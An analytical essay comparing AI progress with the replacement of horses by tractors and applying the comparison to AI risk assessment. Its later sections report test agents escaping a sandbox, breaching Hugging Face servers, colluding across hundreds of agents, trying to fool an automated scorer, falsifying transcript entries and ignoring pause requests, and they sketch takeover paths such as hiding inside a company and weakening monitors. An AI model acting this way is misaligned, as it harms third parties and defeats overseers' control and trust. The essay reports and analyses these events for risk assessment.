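| Time | Computer's rating compared with the grandmaster's | Computer's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years before parity | −1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10 years before | −500 | 5% |
| 5 years before | −250 | 19% |
| Parity | 0 | 50% |
| 5 years after | +250 | 81% |
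| 10 years after | +500 | 95% |

In the first ten years of this table, the computer gains 500 points, but its score rises by only five percentage points. The next 500 points raise its score by 45 percentage points. Someone who watched only the results would see almost no change for a decade and then rapid change, although the computer improved at a constant rate. *step changes from steady progress*, an online note about Jones's talk, warns against using the flat part of the curve to judge how much time remains. When results change slowly, people assume they have a wide margin, but the computer may be about to overtake them.

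The reversal would take longer than the decade Jones gives, however. A player with an expected score of 90% is about 382 points ahead, and one with an expected score of 10% is about 382 points behind. At 50 points a year, the change of about 760 points would take about 15 years. After ten years, the grandmaster's expected score would have fallen from 90% to 34%. If the grandmaster at first won 90% of the games and drew the rest, the expected score would be 95%, and the full reversal would take about 20 years. Either computers improved faster than 50 points a year in that decade or the results changed less than Jones says. Fifteen years is still short compared with forty years of progress, so his general point about chess holds.

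The same reasoning is harder to apply to engines, because farmers would choose between horses and engines by comparing what each cost for the work at hand, not by holding a contest. If every farmer faced the same costs, they would all switch as soon as engines became cheaper. But suppose some farmers would switch only when engines cost half as much as horses, while others would switch even at twice the cost. If engines improved by 20% a decade, it would take 76 years for them to go from twice the cost of horses to half. American farms changed much faster, so the slow, general improvement of engines can't be the whole explanation, and something about tractors in particular must have changed.

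The standard of comparison can also change. Olmstead and Rhode note that selective breeding made farm horses heavier and stronger in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. People can also improve by using better tools, including AI. If grandmasters improved by 10 rating points a year, a computer that improved by 50 would gain only 40 points a year on them, and would take 19 years to go from a 10% to a 90% expected score against them.

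### One crossing or many

Chess is a single task with one agreed measure of success, whereas a job or an economy contains many tasks, and AI may catch up with people on them at very different times. Suppose that all tasks could be placed on something like the Elo scale, and that AI needed a rating 2,000 points higher to match people on the hardest task than on the easiest. If AI improved by 50 points a year, it would match people on the hardest task 40 years after the easiest. If the ratings needed for the tasks were spread evenly over that range, AI would begin to match people on most tasks after 20 years and would need another 20 to match them on all.

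The change on each task would look as sudden as it did in chess. But AI would pass people on only another 2.5% of tasks each year, so total coverage would rise in a straight line. Somebody whose whole job was one of those tasks would be replaced as suddenly as Jones describes, while the economy as a whole would change gradually. A similar contrast appears in the MIT trial of paid work, where progress on written tasks was mostly gradual.

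An uneven spread could mislead people in either direction. If 90% of the tasks lay within the first 300 points, AI would cover them in six years and then take another 34 years to cover the rest. A forecaster who extended the early trend would expect AI to cover the last 10% in less than a year. If the last 10% instead lay within the next 50 points, that forecast would be about right.

The distance in years also depends on how fast AI improves. At 500 points a year, AI would cover a spread of 2,000 points in four years, and the crossing on each task would take about a year and a half. Jones could therefore be right to fear a short transition even if tasks differ a great deal. But his examples measure the speed of progress on single tasks. Nobody has measured the spread between tasks, and there may be no common scale for doing so.

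AI can also overtake humans at a single task at several different times, depending on which human it is compared with. A chess program that gains 50 rating points a year would pass a club player rated 1,500 about 26 years before it passed a champion rated 2,800. In work such as translation, where clients hire people of very different ability, AI may replace some workers long before it can match the best.

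### How machines replaced horses, one task at a time

Jones's account leaves out about a century. The 120 quiet years after 1700 end in 1820, and the collapse he describes starts in 1930. In between, machines took over some of the work horses did, but the number of horses and mules on American farms grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 25.2 million in 1920.

The railways first replaced horses in long-distance passenger transport. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an online essay on whether people could be replaced as horses were, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, before the railway opened. By 1833 there was one. This collapse was even more sudden than the one Jones describes, but it affected only one task on one route.

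On farms, the order in which tractors took over tasks from horses depended on what the tractors could do. Olmstead and Rhode describe the petrol tractors of the 1900s as huge machines modelled on steam ploughs. They could plough, harrow and drive stationary equipment with a belt, but they couldn't cultivate (weed between growing plants) or power machinery that they pulled. The first successful small tractors were also limited. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, explains that Ford's Fordson, the first mass-produced tractor, sat too low to cultivate row crops such as corn and cotton without damaging them.

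| Work that horses did | Main period of change | What made the change possible |
|---|---|---|
| Long-distance coaches, where railways opened | From 1830 | Steam locomotives |
| Hauling in cities | 1910–1925 | Motor vehicles |
| Ploughing in wheat country | 1920s | Small, affordable tractors |
| Cultivating corn | 1930s | Tractors with high clearance and adjustable wheels |
| Hauling on farms | From 1932 | Rubber tyres |
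| Light work with planters and cultivators | Still partly done by horses in the 1950s | |

The last row comes from Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a US Department of Agriculture study. By 1956, the average horse-drawn machine covered less than half the acreage it had in 1941. The work still left to horses was light, so, as with AI, the remaining tasks were not simply the most demanding ones.

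Olmstead and Rhode also estimate that tractors supplied 11% of the pulling power on American farms in 1920, 40% in 1930, 65% in 1940, 88% in 1950 and 97% in 1960. The rise from 65% to 97% therefore took 20 years, as long as the rise from 11% to 65%. Share of power is not the same as share of tasks, because a tractor can provide a lot of power and still be unable to weed a cornfield. But the difference between "most" and "all" was clear in 1940, when tractors supplied almost two-thirds of the power, yet only 4.5% of farms had tractors and no horses or mules. About four-fifths of the farms with tractors also kept horses or mules.

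Some of those farmers may have kept their horses out of habit or affection. In 1940, only about 6% of the animals that disappeared from farms went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. But Olmstead and Rhode think that in most cases farmers kept horses because tractors could do only some of the work. By the early 1940s, tractors could do all of it on most farms. Tractors thus took perhaps a decade to go from doing most of the work to being able to do all of it, and the animals took longer to disappear.

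### More tasks or lower costs

A machine can replace people or animals by becoming able to do more tasks, which raises coverage in the ordinary sense, or by doing the tasks it can already do at a lower cost. Jones's examples combine the two. Claude took over the questions colleagues used to ask him because it had become good enough to answer them, and its low cost then gave colleagues little reason to ask a person.

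We can tell these causes apart by comparing how tractors spread among farms growing different crops. If price had been the only obstacle, cheaper tractors should have spread in both corn and wheat country. If the obstacle was what tractors could do, corn farmers should have waited for a different machine. Gross tested this with census data on about a thousand Midwestern counties. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with tractors rose by 0.4 percentage points more for each additional percentage point of farmland in wheat, but the increase was unrelated to the share in corn. Between 1930 and 1940, the pattern reversed.

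The Farmall, which International Harvester introduced in the mid-1920s and competitors soon imitated, changed this. It could plough, cultivate and help with the harvest, in row crops as well as grain. Earlier, in January 1922, Ford had cut the price of the Fordson from $625 to $395, but Corn Belt farmers still relied mainly on horses. Gross says early tractors could not replace their animals "at any price". He also checked whether farm size, access to credit, New Deal aid and several other factors could explain the timing, and the pattern held up.

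According to a contemporary study that Gross cites, early tractors could do 77% of the field operations in common grains but only 38% in row crops. A typical corn farm could do all its work with five or six horses, but the operations the tractor couldn't do still required four to six, so a tractor replaced hardly any horses. Cultivating was the main work that kept horses on these farms. Once a tractor could do that too, the farmer could sell the whole team.

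International Harvester also nearly abandoned the Farmall. Its executives voted in 1921 to stop funding the project, and the company's president saved it with money he had set aside. Ford had no such project. Gross estimates that if tractors had spread as fast in corn country as in wheat country, the Midwest would have had about a quarter more of them in 1930. Large unmet demand did not guarantee that anyone would quickly build a machine for the remaining tasks, which is a reason for caution about forecasts that AI will soon cover whatever tasks are valuable.

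Cost also mattered. In Olmstead and Rhode's statistical model, cheaper tractors and fuel relative to farm wages account for about 22% of the growth in the odds that a farm had a tractor, and larger farms account for about 8%. Most of the rest is a time trend, which supports a large role for better tractors but doesn't prove it, because the trend also includes the spread of information and anything else that changed over time.

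Competition also made horses cheaper. The real value of a grown horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. Tractors caused part of both declines by reducing the demand for horses and feed. In the South, low horse prices helped delay the adoption of tractors. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped horses they had taken as trade-ins to southern buyers. If AI drives down wages for some kinds of work, employers may keep people in those jobs longer, but the workers will be poorer.

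### When replacing one task created more work

Railways made long-distance transport much cheaper than horses could, yet they increased the demand for horses, which still had to carry passengers and goods to and from stations. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the number of horses in British transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. With canals, too, the overall demand for horses rose or at least held steady as traffic grew. Some people had predicted that transport would need far fewer horses, because a horse can pull about 50 times as much on a canal as in a cart.

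In both cases the cost of one task fell sharply while horses remained necessary for others. The tractor also led farms to use more power. Pulling power on American farms rose more than fourfold between 1910 and 1960, although farmers harvested about the same area. But almost all of the additional power came from tractors, because by then they could do nearly every task. Growth in demand helped horses only where it included work that machines couldn't do.

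This weakens a claim in *step changes from steady progress*, which says that cheaper traction could not have sustained demand for horses because it only made people want more engines. For most of the nineteenth century, it increased demand for horses too. That ended when motor vehicles could also handle the local journeys. The same point qualifies Jones's example, since the additional questions at Anthropic went to Claude. If many of Claude's answers had needed a follow-up from an experienced colleague, the human workload might have grown.

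Cotton is a similar case, with people instead of horses. Picking it took many workers, and for a long time no machine did it well. Olmstead and Rhode cite the economic historian Warren Whatley, who argued that a planter who replaced workers with tractors for the rest of the year might not find enough pickers at harvest. One remaining task could therefore preserve employment in tasks that a machine already did. In 1940 only 3.6% of farms in the East South Central states (Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi) had a tractor, compared with 39.9% in the East North Central states, which include Illinois and Ohio. Small farms and cheap horses also contributed to the difference.

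### How far the analogy applies to people

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses as early as 1966. His warning seemed to be coming true when US unemployment passed 10% in 1982, after rising from one business cycle to the next, but unemployment has generally been far lower since then. His failed prediction is a reason to be careful with the comparison, but it doesn't refute it, because the technology of 1982 could do only a small part of what people do, much as the locomotive could do only a small part of what horses did.

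People's most important advantage over horses is that they can do many kinds of work. Owners could move their horses from coaches to delivery carts, but nearly all the jobs available to horses involved pulling or carrying something. The tractor displaced farm workers as well as horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it had reduced the need for labour by at least 1.7 million workers, which is 27% of the decline in farm employment since 1910. Unlike the horses, those workers could look for jobs in factories, shops and offices, though many must have found the move hard.

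People can also own the machines. A horse received nothing from the tractor that replaced it, whereas a person with shares or land can become richer as wages fall. This protects people only in proportion to what they own, and those who live only on wages are closer to the horse's position. They can still vote for taxes, benefits or rules that reserve certain work for people. Horses could not, and the Horse Association of America, which blamed tractors for many of the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s, lobbied on behalf of people with an interest in horses.

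Finally, breeders controlled the number of horses and raised fewer when breeding became unprofitable. Employers don't control how many people are born, so even if AI replaced human workers as engines replaced horses, the direct parallel would be a fall in employment and wages, not in population.

Versatility helps only as long as there is some task that people do better or more cheaply. Economists often answer that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, since even a machine that is better at everything has to spend its time on one task rather than another. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses a simple example to explain why this didn't save the horse:

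| | Ploughing in a day | Or transport in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 acre | 5 ton-miles |
| Tractor | 5 acres | 50 ton-miles |

The tractor is better than the horse at both ploughing and transport, but the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. The tractor gives up 10 ton-miles of transport for each acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only 5. A farmer with three acres to plough should therefore have the horse plough one, which frees the tractor to carry another 10 ton-miles. But if the profit on those 10 ton-miles is less than the daily cost of keeping the horse, the farmer is better off without it. Comparative advantage guarantees that the horse can do something useful, but not that the work will cover the cost of keeping it.

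Tractors also lowered the price of feed, so it isn't obvious why keeping a horse became unprofitable. In a discussion below the essay, its author suggests that the other costs, such as shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, did not fall as feed prices did. According to Olmstead and Rhode, by 1944 tractors were saving about 760 million hours a year in caring for draft animals, compared with 940 million hours in the fields. People could face the same problem if AI made food and software very cheap but left housing expensive.

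The essay's author also sketches a model of wages once machines can do everything. Output comes either from people working with equipment or from fully automated production, and investors put their money where it earns more. If *A*<sub>*h*</sub> is the productivity of the technology that people use, *A*<sub>*r*</sub> is the productivity of full automation, and equipment has its traditional one-third share in human production, then wages are proportional to

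*A*<sub>*h*</sub><sup>3/2</sup> / *A*<sub>*r*</sub><sup>1/2</sup>

Wages stay constant if the tools that help people improve a third as fast as full automation. If full automation improves by 10% a year and the tools that help people improve by 1.5%, wages fall by about 2.75% a year and halve in 25 years. Wages fall because investors move their money from equipment for workers to machines that don't need workers.

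This model assumes from the start that machines can do every task. The two ways of producing are perfect substitutes, so there is no essential task that only people can do. If there were, better machines could raise wages, as railways raised the demand for horses. The two models don't contradict each other, because one describes an economy where some tasks still require people and the other an economy where none do. Even in the second economy, people could keep their jobs at good wages if the tools that help them improved fast enough.

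Some work would remain because customers want a person to do it. This could include performing, sport and some kinds of care. Similarly, horses still race and give rides. Olmstead and Rhode cite a survey that counted 5.3 million horses and other equines in the United States in 1999, almost all of them for recreation. That is about a fifth of the number on farms in 1920. Work of this kind can therefore be substantial, although for horses it replaced only a small part of what they had done before.

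Other human tasks may disappear even if people remain just as good at them. Another participant in the discussion observes that horses probably became less productive in towns because cities rebuilt their roads for cars and left nowhere to tie up a horse. Similarly, someone whose strength is coordinating colleagues would have less to contribute if nearly all of them were AI systems that communicated faster than a person could follow.

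## What the difference means for risk assessment

Some of the risks that people associate with AI might arise only once it can do nearly all tasks, just as horses lost most of their work only after engines could do nearly all of it. Other risks require much less. An AI could help someone break into a hospital's computers even if it couldn't do many unrelated tasks. A risk assessment therefore needs to identify, for each risk, which tasks AI must be able to do before the harm can happen, and which of those tasks people might do for it.

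### How much coverage each risk needs

Misuse requires the narrowest range of AI capabilities. A person who wants to cause harm supplies the motive, the target and the money, so AI only has to do the steps that this person can't. In a cyberattack, that might be finding flaws in software. In a biological attack, it might be expert planning, although somebody would still have to do the laboratory work. Even so, one narrow skill is rarely enough. Morris and colleagues note that such attacks require a combination of reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge.

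Runaway AI research, in which AI systems build better successors without people, requires AI to do every necessary task in one field. It would have to choose questions, write code, run experiments and judge the results, but it could be useless at law or nursing. If one step still needs a person, AI can speed up the research, but the time that person takes limits the speedup. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reported in late November 2026 that nobody had achieved fully autonomous improvement of this kind. In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute wrote that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

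The phrase "loss of control" covers both brief and permanent failures. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, defines it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A fairly narrow system could cause a brief loss of control if it were good at getting around restrictions. A permanent loss of control seems to require much more capability, because people run the power stations and chip factories that AI depends on and could stop running them.

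Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with their robots, factories and power supply, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. Its robots would have to repair power lines, mine quartz, turn it into chips and build data centres. Eventually the population would have to find substitutes for materials that ran out. This requires less than the ability to do "all tasks", since the AI systems would not have to teach children or write novels. But they would also need enough robots to do the work, not just the ability to do it.

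Cotra argues that AI would have to be self-sufficient before it killed everyone, because otherwise it would destroy itself too. That assumes it values its own survival and doesn't kill people by accident. She also thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for important physical work. Self-sufficiency is therefore necessary for one kind of lasting loss of control, but perhaps not for all kinds.

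People can also lose influence without any AI disobeying them. Employers need workers, and governments need their taxes and cooperation, which gives ordinary people some leverage over both. AI would weaken that leverage if it were good enough and cheap enough at most work. Morris and colleagues think AI could replace people in particular sectors well before it reaches the higher levels of AGI, if it is competent across the board and very strong at the skills those sectors need. They suggest that jagged systems will tend to complement workers, while smoother ones might have little effect until they become cheaper than people and then replace workers quickly. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the weak-link models, in which the remaining human tasks become more valuable.

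| Risk | What AI has to cover | What people might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse in cyber or biology | The steps of one plan that the user can't do | Choose the target, pay, provide access, do physical work |
| Runaway AI research | Every necessary step of AI research | Supply chips and electricity |
| Lasting loss of control | Everything that keeps AI running, unless people go on doing it | Physical work, if AI can pay, deceive or coerce them |
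| Loss of economic or political leverage | Most work, at an acceptable quality and price | A minority of essential or personal tasks |

### The remaining tasks as a safeguard

A very jagged system may be a specialist that can't carry out a complex plan across several fields by itself. Morris and colleagues argue that such a system would still need people to do what it can't, and that people would probably supervise it more closely because of its limitations. It might therefore be less likely to escape human control than a smoother system.

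The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments published in February, gave this view some support. It found that existing AI lacked the full set of abilities needed for a complete loss of control, according to *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. It also found that models became less reliable in projects with many steps, and that agents couldn't yet do the long-term planning needed to automate many jobs fully, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The review didn't claim that experts agreed about the future. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that some experts consider a loss of control implausible, while others consider it likely enough to take seriously.

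In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how long AI will depend on people. Lee thinks robots may do 99% of many jobs but still need someone nearby for the other 1%. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, that person has to be at the mine. He estimates that the mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces a modern economy depends on would together require tens of millions of people. AI might also lack knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

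Cotra replies that companies have a strong reason to train AI on this knowledge, because chip factories can't keep up with demand. A sufficiently capable system could also learn an unfamiliar job as people do, by reading, trying it and doing it badly at first. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. His evidence includes delivery robots that worked well six years ago and still aren't everywhere. That is a good reason to expect physical automation to spread slowly, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if AI were much better than today's engineers at designing and repairing robots.

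The safeguard also depends on people noticing a problem and withholding their work. Someone who maintains a power station can't tell whether an AI in a data centre the station powers still follows its developer's instructions. Ten million people who each did a small, essential task could stop AI if they acted together, but AI might easily replace any one who refused alone.

### Unevenness as a hazard

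Gaps in a system's abilities can also make its strengths more dangerous. Morris and colleagues use "Golem Problem" to describe a system with superhuman ability in a narrow field but too little common sense to operate safely. It might pursue a narrowly defined objective without anticipating the consequences. Other systems might be very persuasive but often wrong, or skilled at cyberattacks and easy to persuade to break their safety rules.

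People may also trust such a system too much. A user who judges AI by its best work, as one might judge a colleague, may check the difficult part of a report and miss a basic mistake on the next page. For this reason, Morris and colleagues want users to see a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses, though they admit it might confuse some users.

Toner worries about the order in which abilities arrive. Many people hope to use AI to protect against AI, for example by automating safety research, cyberdefence or defence against biological attacks. Waiting until AI is good enough at this work might make sense if it improved evenly, but if progress is uneven, protective work could be one of the areas that lag, so she thinks people should push it forward now.

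One reason to expect such a lag in computer security is that an attack either works or fails, which makes it easy to score in training, whereas nobody can be sure that a system has no flaws left. Morris and colleagues describe a case in which AI suddenly became much better at finding flaws in software and attackers got into power grids or banks before their owners could respond. But defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws first, and they don't have to hide while doing so. Which side gains more probably depends on how quickly organizations install repairs, and many are slow.

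These dangers don't refute the argument that uneven ability is a safeguard, because that argument mostly concerns different risks. A missing ability can prevent AI from keeping itself running without people, but it may not stop a criminal from using AI if he has that ability himself.

### Getting around the gaps

The tasks AI can't do limit it only if people won't do them on its behalf. Lee accepts that AI might be able to run a whole society by directing people with cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them, although he doubts that people would put up with it. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, mentions a similar idea in which superintelligent AI coaches unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. Cotra adds that AI might manipulate or coerce people, perhaps in secret. Paying people ordinary wages might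 also be enough to get the tasks done, since workers who get their instructions through an app may not know who wrote them.

Another way round a gap is to combine AI systems with different strengths. Repeated attempts can help too, and they matter most in long plans. If a plan has *n* steps, each try at a step succeeds with probability *p*, and the system gets up to *k* independent tries at each step, then

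chance of completing the plan = (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>

For a plan with 32 steps, this gives:

| Success rate per try | One try per step | Two tries | Three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 27% | 77% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% | 97% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | More than 99% |

A system that succeeds at 90% of steps will complete a 32-step plan only about one time in thirty if it gets one try at each step, so it looks harmless. With a second try at each step, it will complete the plan most of the time, even though it is no more capable.

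The calculation assumes that failures are random, that the system recognizes them, and that they don't alert anyone who can stop the plan. If half of the failures occur because the system can't do the step, then 5% of steps are impossible for it, and even unlimited tries would complete only 19% of plans. If each failed try has a 20% chance of alerting someone who can stop the plan, the success rate with two tries per step falls from 72% to 40%, and unlimited tries raise it only to 49%. Repeated tries therefore help much more with random failures than with missing abilities or alert defenders.

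### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test with this number of steps. The institute built a simulated company network and told AI models to take it over, a task it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

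The AI Security Institute later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview soon succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. These are probably not the latest results. In late 2026, the news aggregator behind AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* carried a headline about OpenAI models passing what it called the hardest UK cybersecurity test.

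If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a success rate of 96.3% per step to complete 3 attempts in 10, and 98.4% to complete 6. So a small gain in reliability can double the number of completed attacks. With only ten attempts for each version, though, chance could also explain the difference.

The steps probably weren't equally hard. If they had been, failed attempts should have stopped after about 12 steps on average, but the seven failures in the first test must have averaged about 18. This suggests that a few difficult steps later in the attack caused many of the failures. An attacker who needs full control of a network gets nothing from an attempt that stops just short of it, even though an average of 22 steps out of 32 sounds like "most" of an attack.

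The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it access. It couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The calculation with alerts shows that these could make a large difference. The test is good evidence that misuse doesn't require broad coverage or an expert user, but it isn't evidence that AI can overcome active defenders.

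### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real systems during an OpenAI test of how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents got out of their restricted environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of the platform's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

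Outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained falsified entries, all small in scale. The researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They admit that the AI agents' analysis was often unreliable, so the figures are approximate, especially the smaller ones.

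The agents were highly skilled, but their attack didn't raise their scores at all. Most already had the correct answers and believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them, which OpenAI's version didn't do. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. This is close to the Golem Problem, except that some agents recognized that attacking another company was probably outside their task and continued anyway. Better judgement about consequences might not have stopped them if their training had taught them to care mainly about the score.

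The breach also shows that combining systems can fill gaps in what each can do alone. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Their coordination was imperfect, and one group of agents kept blocking another group's work and ignored its requests to pause. Even so, a test that measures one agent at a time could badly underestimate what several hundred can do.

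Human oversight ended the breach, but slowly. An internal team at OpenAI noticed unauthorized messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert decided there was no need to stop the test. On 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI detected the suspicious activity that led to its full response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded the company had missed several warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI says the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the breach is stronger evidence about what can happen inside an AI company than about the products its customers use.

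### Was the breach a step towards takeover?

Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she personally felt the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. She thinks agents will probably be able to establish a hidden presence inside an AI company within about six months. They could then recruit later, more capable models and weaken the systems that monitor them. People would keep supplying electricity and chips, and would hand over more of the company's work. Once governments and armed forces also depended on these systems, AI could seize power without ever being self-sufficient.

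"50% of the way" is hard to interpret when nobody can measure progress toward takeover. One reader of Cotra's essay listed possible mechanisms, from a sudden robot coup to nuclear threats, and thought most would be out of reach in the next six months. Another took her to be predicting only the hidden presence by then, with the later steps taking longer. That reading makes the forecast easier to accept, but it leaves most of the steps to takeover without direct evidence. The July agents didn't stay hidden for months, win people over or keep control after the company responded.

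Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who speaks only for himself, is also alarmed. According to the introduction to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he thinks the attack developed almost as an attempted takeover would. In his view, it differed mainly in that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and didn't aim to take over completely. If he is right, the July breach differed from an attempted takeover mostly in the agents' goals, and agents might not need to be able to do more tasks to attempt one.

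Lianhe Zaobao points out that carrying out a single intrusion is very different from holding on to resources for a long time and preventing people from intervening. OpenAI contained the agents soon after it understood what was happening. But Cotra notes that the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, so the fact that they were caught is weak evidence about whether agents that did try to hide would be.

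Some of the disagreement is about what "loss of control" means. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says loss-of-control events are already happening. By the UN panel's definition, he has a good case, because for some days OpenAI wasn't reliably constraining its agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "complete loss of control" for cases in which regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible, which was far from true of the July breach.

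### Official assessments after the breach

In its assessment published on 21 September, the UN panel found that stopping the July incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control more capable agents. It thought the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic security, but it was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal their actions. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

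In the November letter that The Straits Times describes, the AI Security Institute said it was "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. It saw no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He also said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack that forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. His statements are not a published analysis, but if they are correct, misuse of AI is already causing harm.

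These assessments are compatible with the February finding that AI lacked the abilities needed for a complete loss of control. That finding was about what AI could do at the time, whereas the later assessments are about whether people's safeguards will keep up. None of them depends on AI being better than people at everything.

### Thresholds by domain and the capability floor

Leading developers have safety frameworks that describe what they will do as their models become more dangerous. These frameworks mostly set thresholds by domain, such as cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each domain, the developer describes a worrying level of ability, tests new models for it and promises stronger safeguards if a model reaches it. A model can cross the threshold for cyberattacks even if it fails at unrelated everyday tasks. Setting thresholds by domain is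 sensible because misuse depends on strength in one domain, which an average over all tasks would hide.

Morris and colleagues argue that developers should also track the capability floor, the level a system reaches on its weakest tasks. They expect a rising floor to give early warning, because it makes dangerous strengths in particular fields more likely to develop and may be a sign that a system is becoming able to carry out plans that need many different abilities. But they don't want developers to track only the floor, since a sudden gain in one dangerous ability could then come as a surprise.

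Suppose an attack needs four abilities, and a model succeeds at them 95%, 90%, 90% and 30% of the time. If these successes are independent, the attack works 23% of the time. Perfecting the strongest ability would raise this only to 24%, while raising the weakest to 90% would triple it to 69%. A developer who tested only the model's strongest ability would miss most of the increase in risk.

If the same model were hopeless at composing music, its general floor would be very low, but that would make no difference to the attack. The useful measure is the model's floor on the tasks that a particular threat requires, excluding any that a human accomplice could easily do. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to find out how jaggedness relates to actual risks, so a single number for the floor or for jaggedness isn't yet enough to decide whether a model is safe to release.

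Even a good measure of both strengths and weaknesses would have missed part of what happened in July. Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, names three conditions for a loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Capability thresholds address only the ability. Testing for them can create the other two, as it did when OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks and removed safeguards to find out what they could do. Developers need to test for dangerous abilities, but they have to treat the tests as a risk in themselves.

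Monitoring may also become less reliable. Business Standard cites an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some advanced models inside AI companies show signs of concealing their reasoning or giving misleading explanations to the people who check them. If the report is right, people will find AI harder to supervise as it improves, even if AI never becomes better than they are at supervising.

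### Errors in both directions

One error is to treat "most" as "all". Cotra told the podcast 80,000 Hours about a panel she was on in New York. The moderator defined AGI as AI "that can do everything humans can do" and asked whether it was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight people raised their hands. Cotra didn't, though she expects self-sufficient AI sooner than most people do. She thinks the meaning of AGI has become watered down, so some of those who raised their hands may have had a much weaker system in mind than the moderator had defined.

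In risk assessment, mistaking AI that can do most tasks for AI that can do all of them leads people to plan for the wrong situation. A government that believes AI no longer needs people may overlook the power it still has over chips, electricity and access to computers. A company may put off work on defence because it expects AI to be equally good at everything by the time it matters. As Toner argues, who gains power in the meantime, and which protections are ready, can affect everything that comes later.

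It is also a mistake to treat an AI as safe because it can't do every task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did harm even though they couldn't have maintained a power station. A failed test doesn't prove that a dangerous plan is impossible either, since a second attempt, another system or a paid assistant may be enough to complete it. The tasks AI still can't do protect most against AI that tries to survive without people, somewhat against a loss of economic leverage, and very little against misuse.

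The last task left to people would also be hard to use as a warning sign. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, many robots are at work and people still do a few jobs. Nobody would be sure whether those people were irreplaceable or merely convenient. She therefore argues for putting safeguards in place before AI is obviously self-sufficient.
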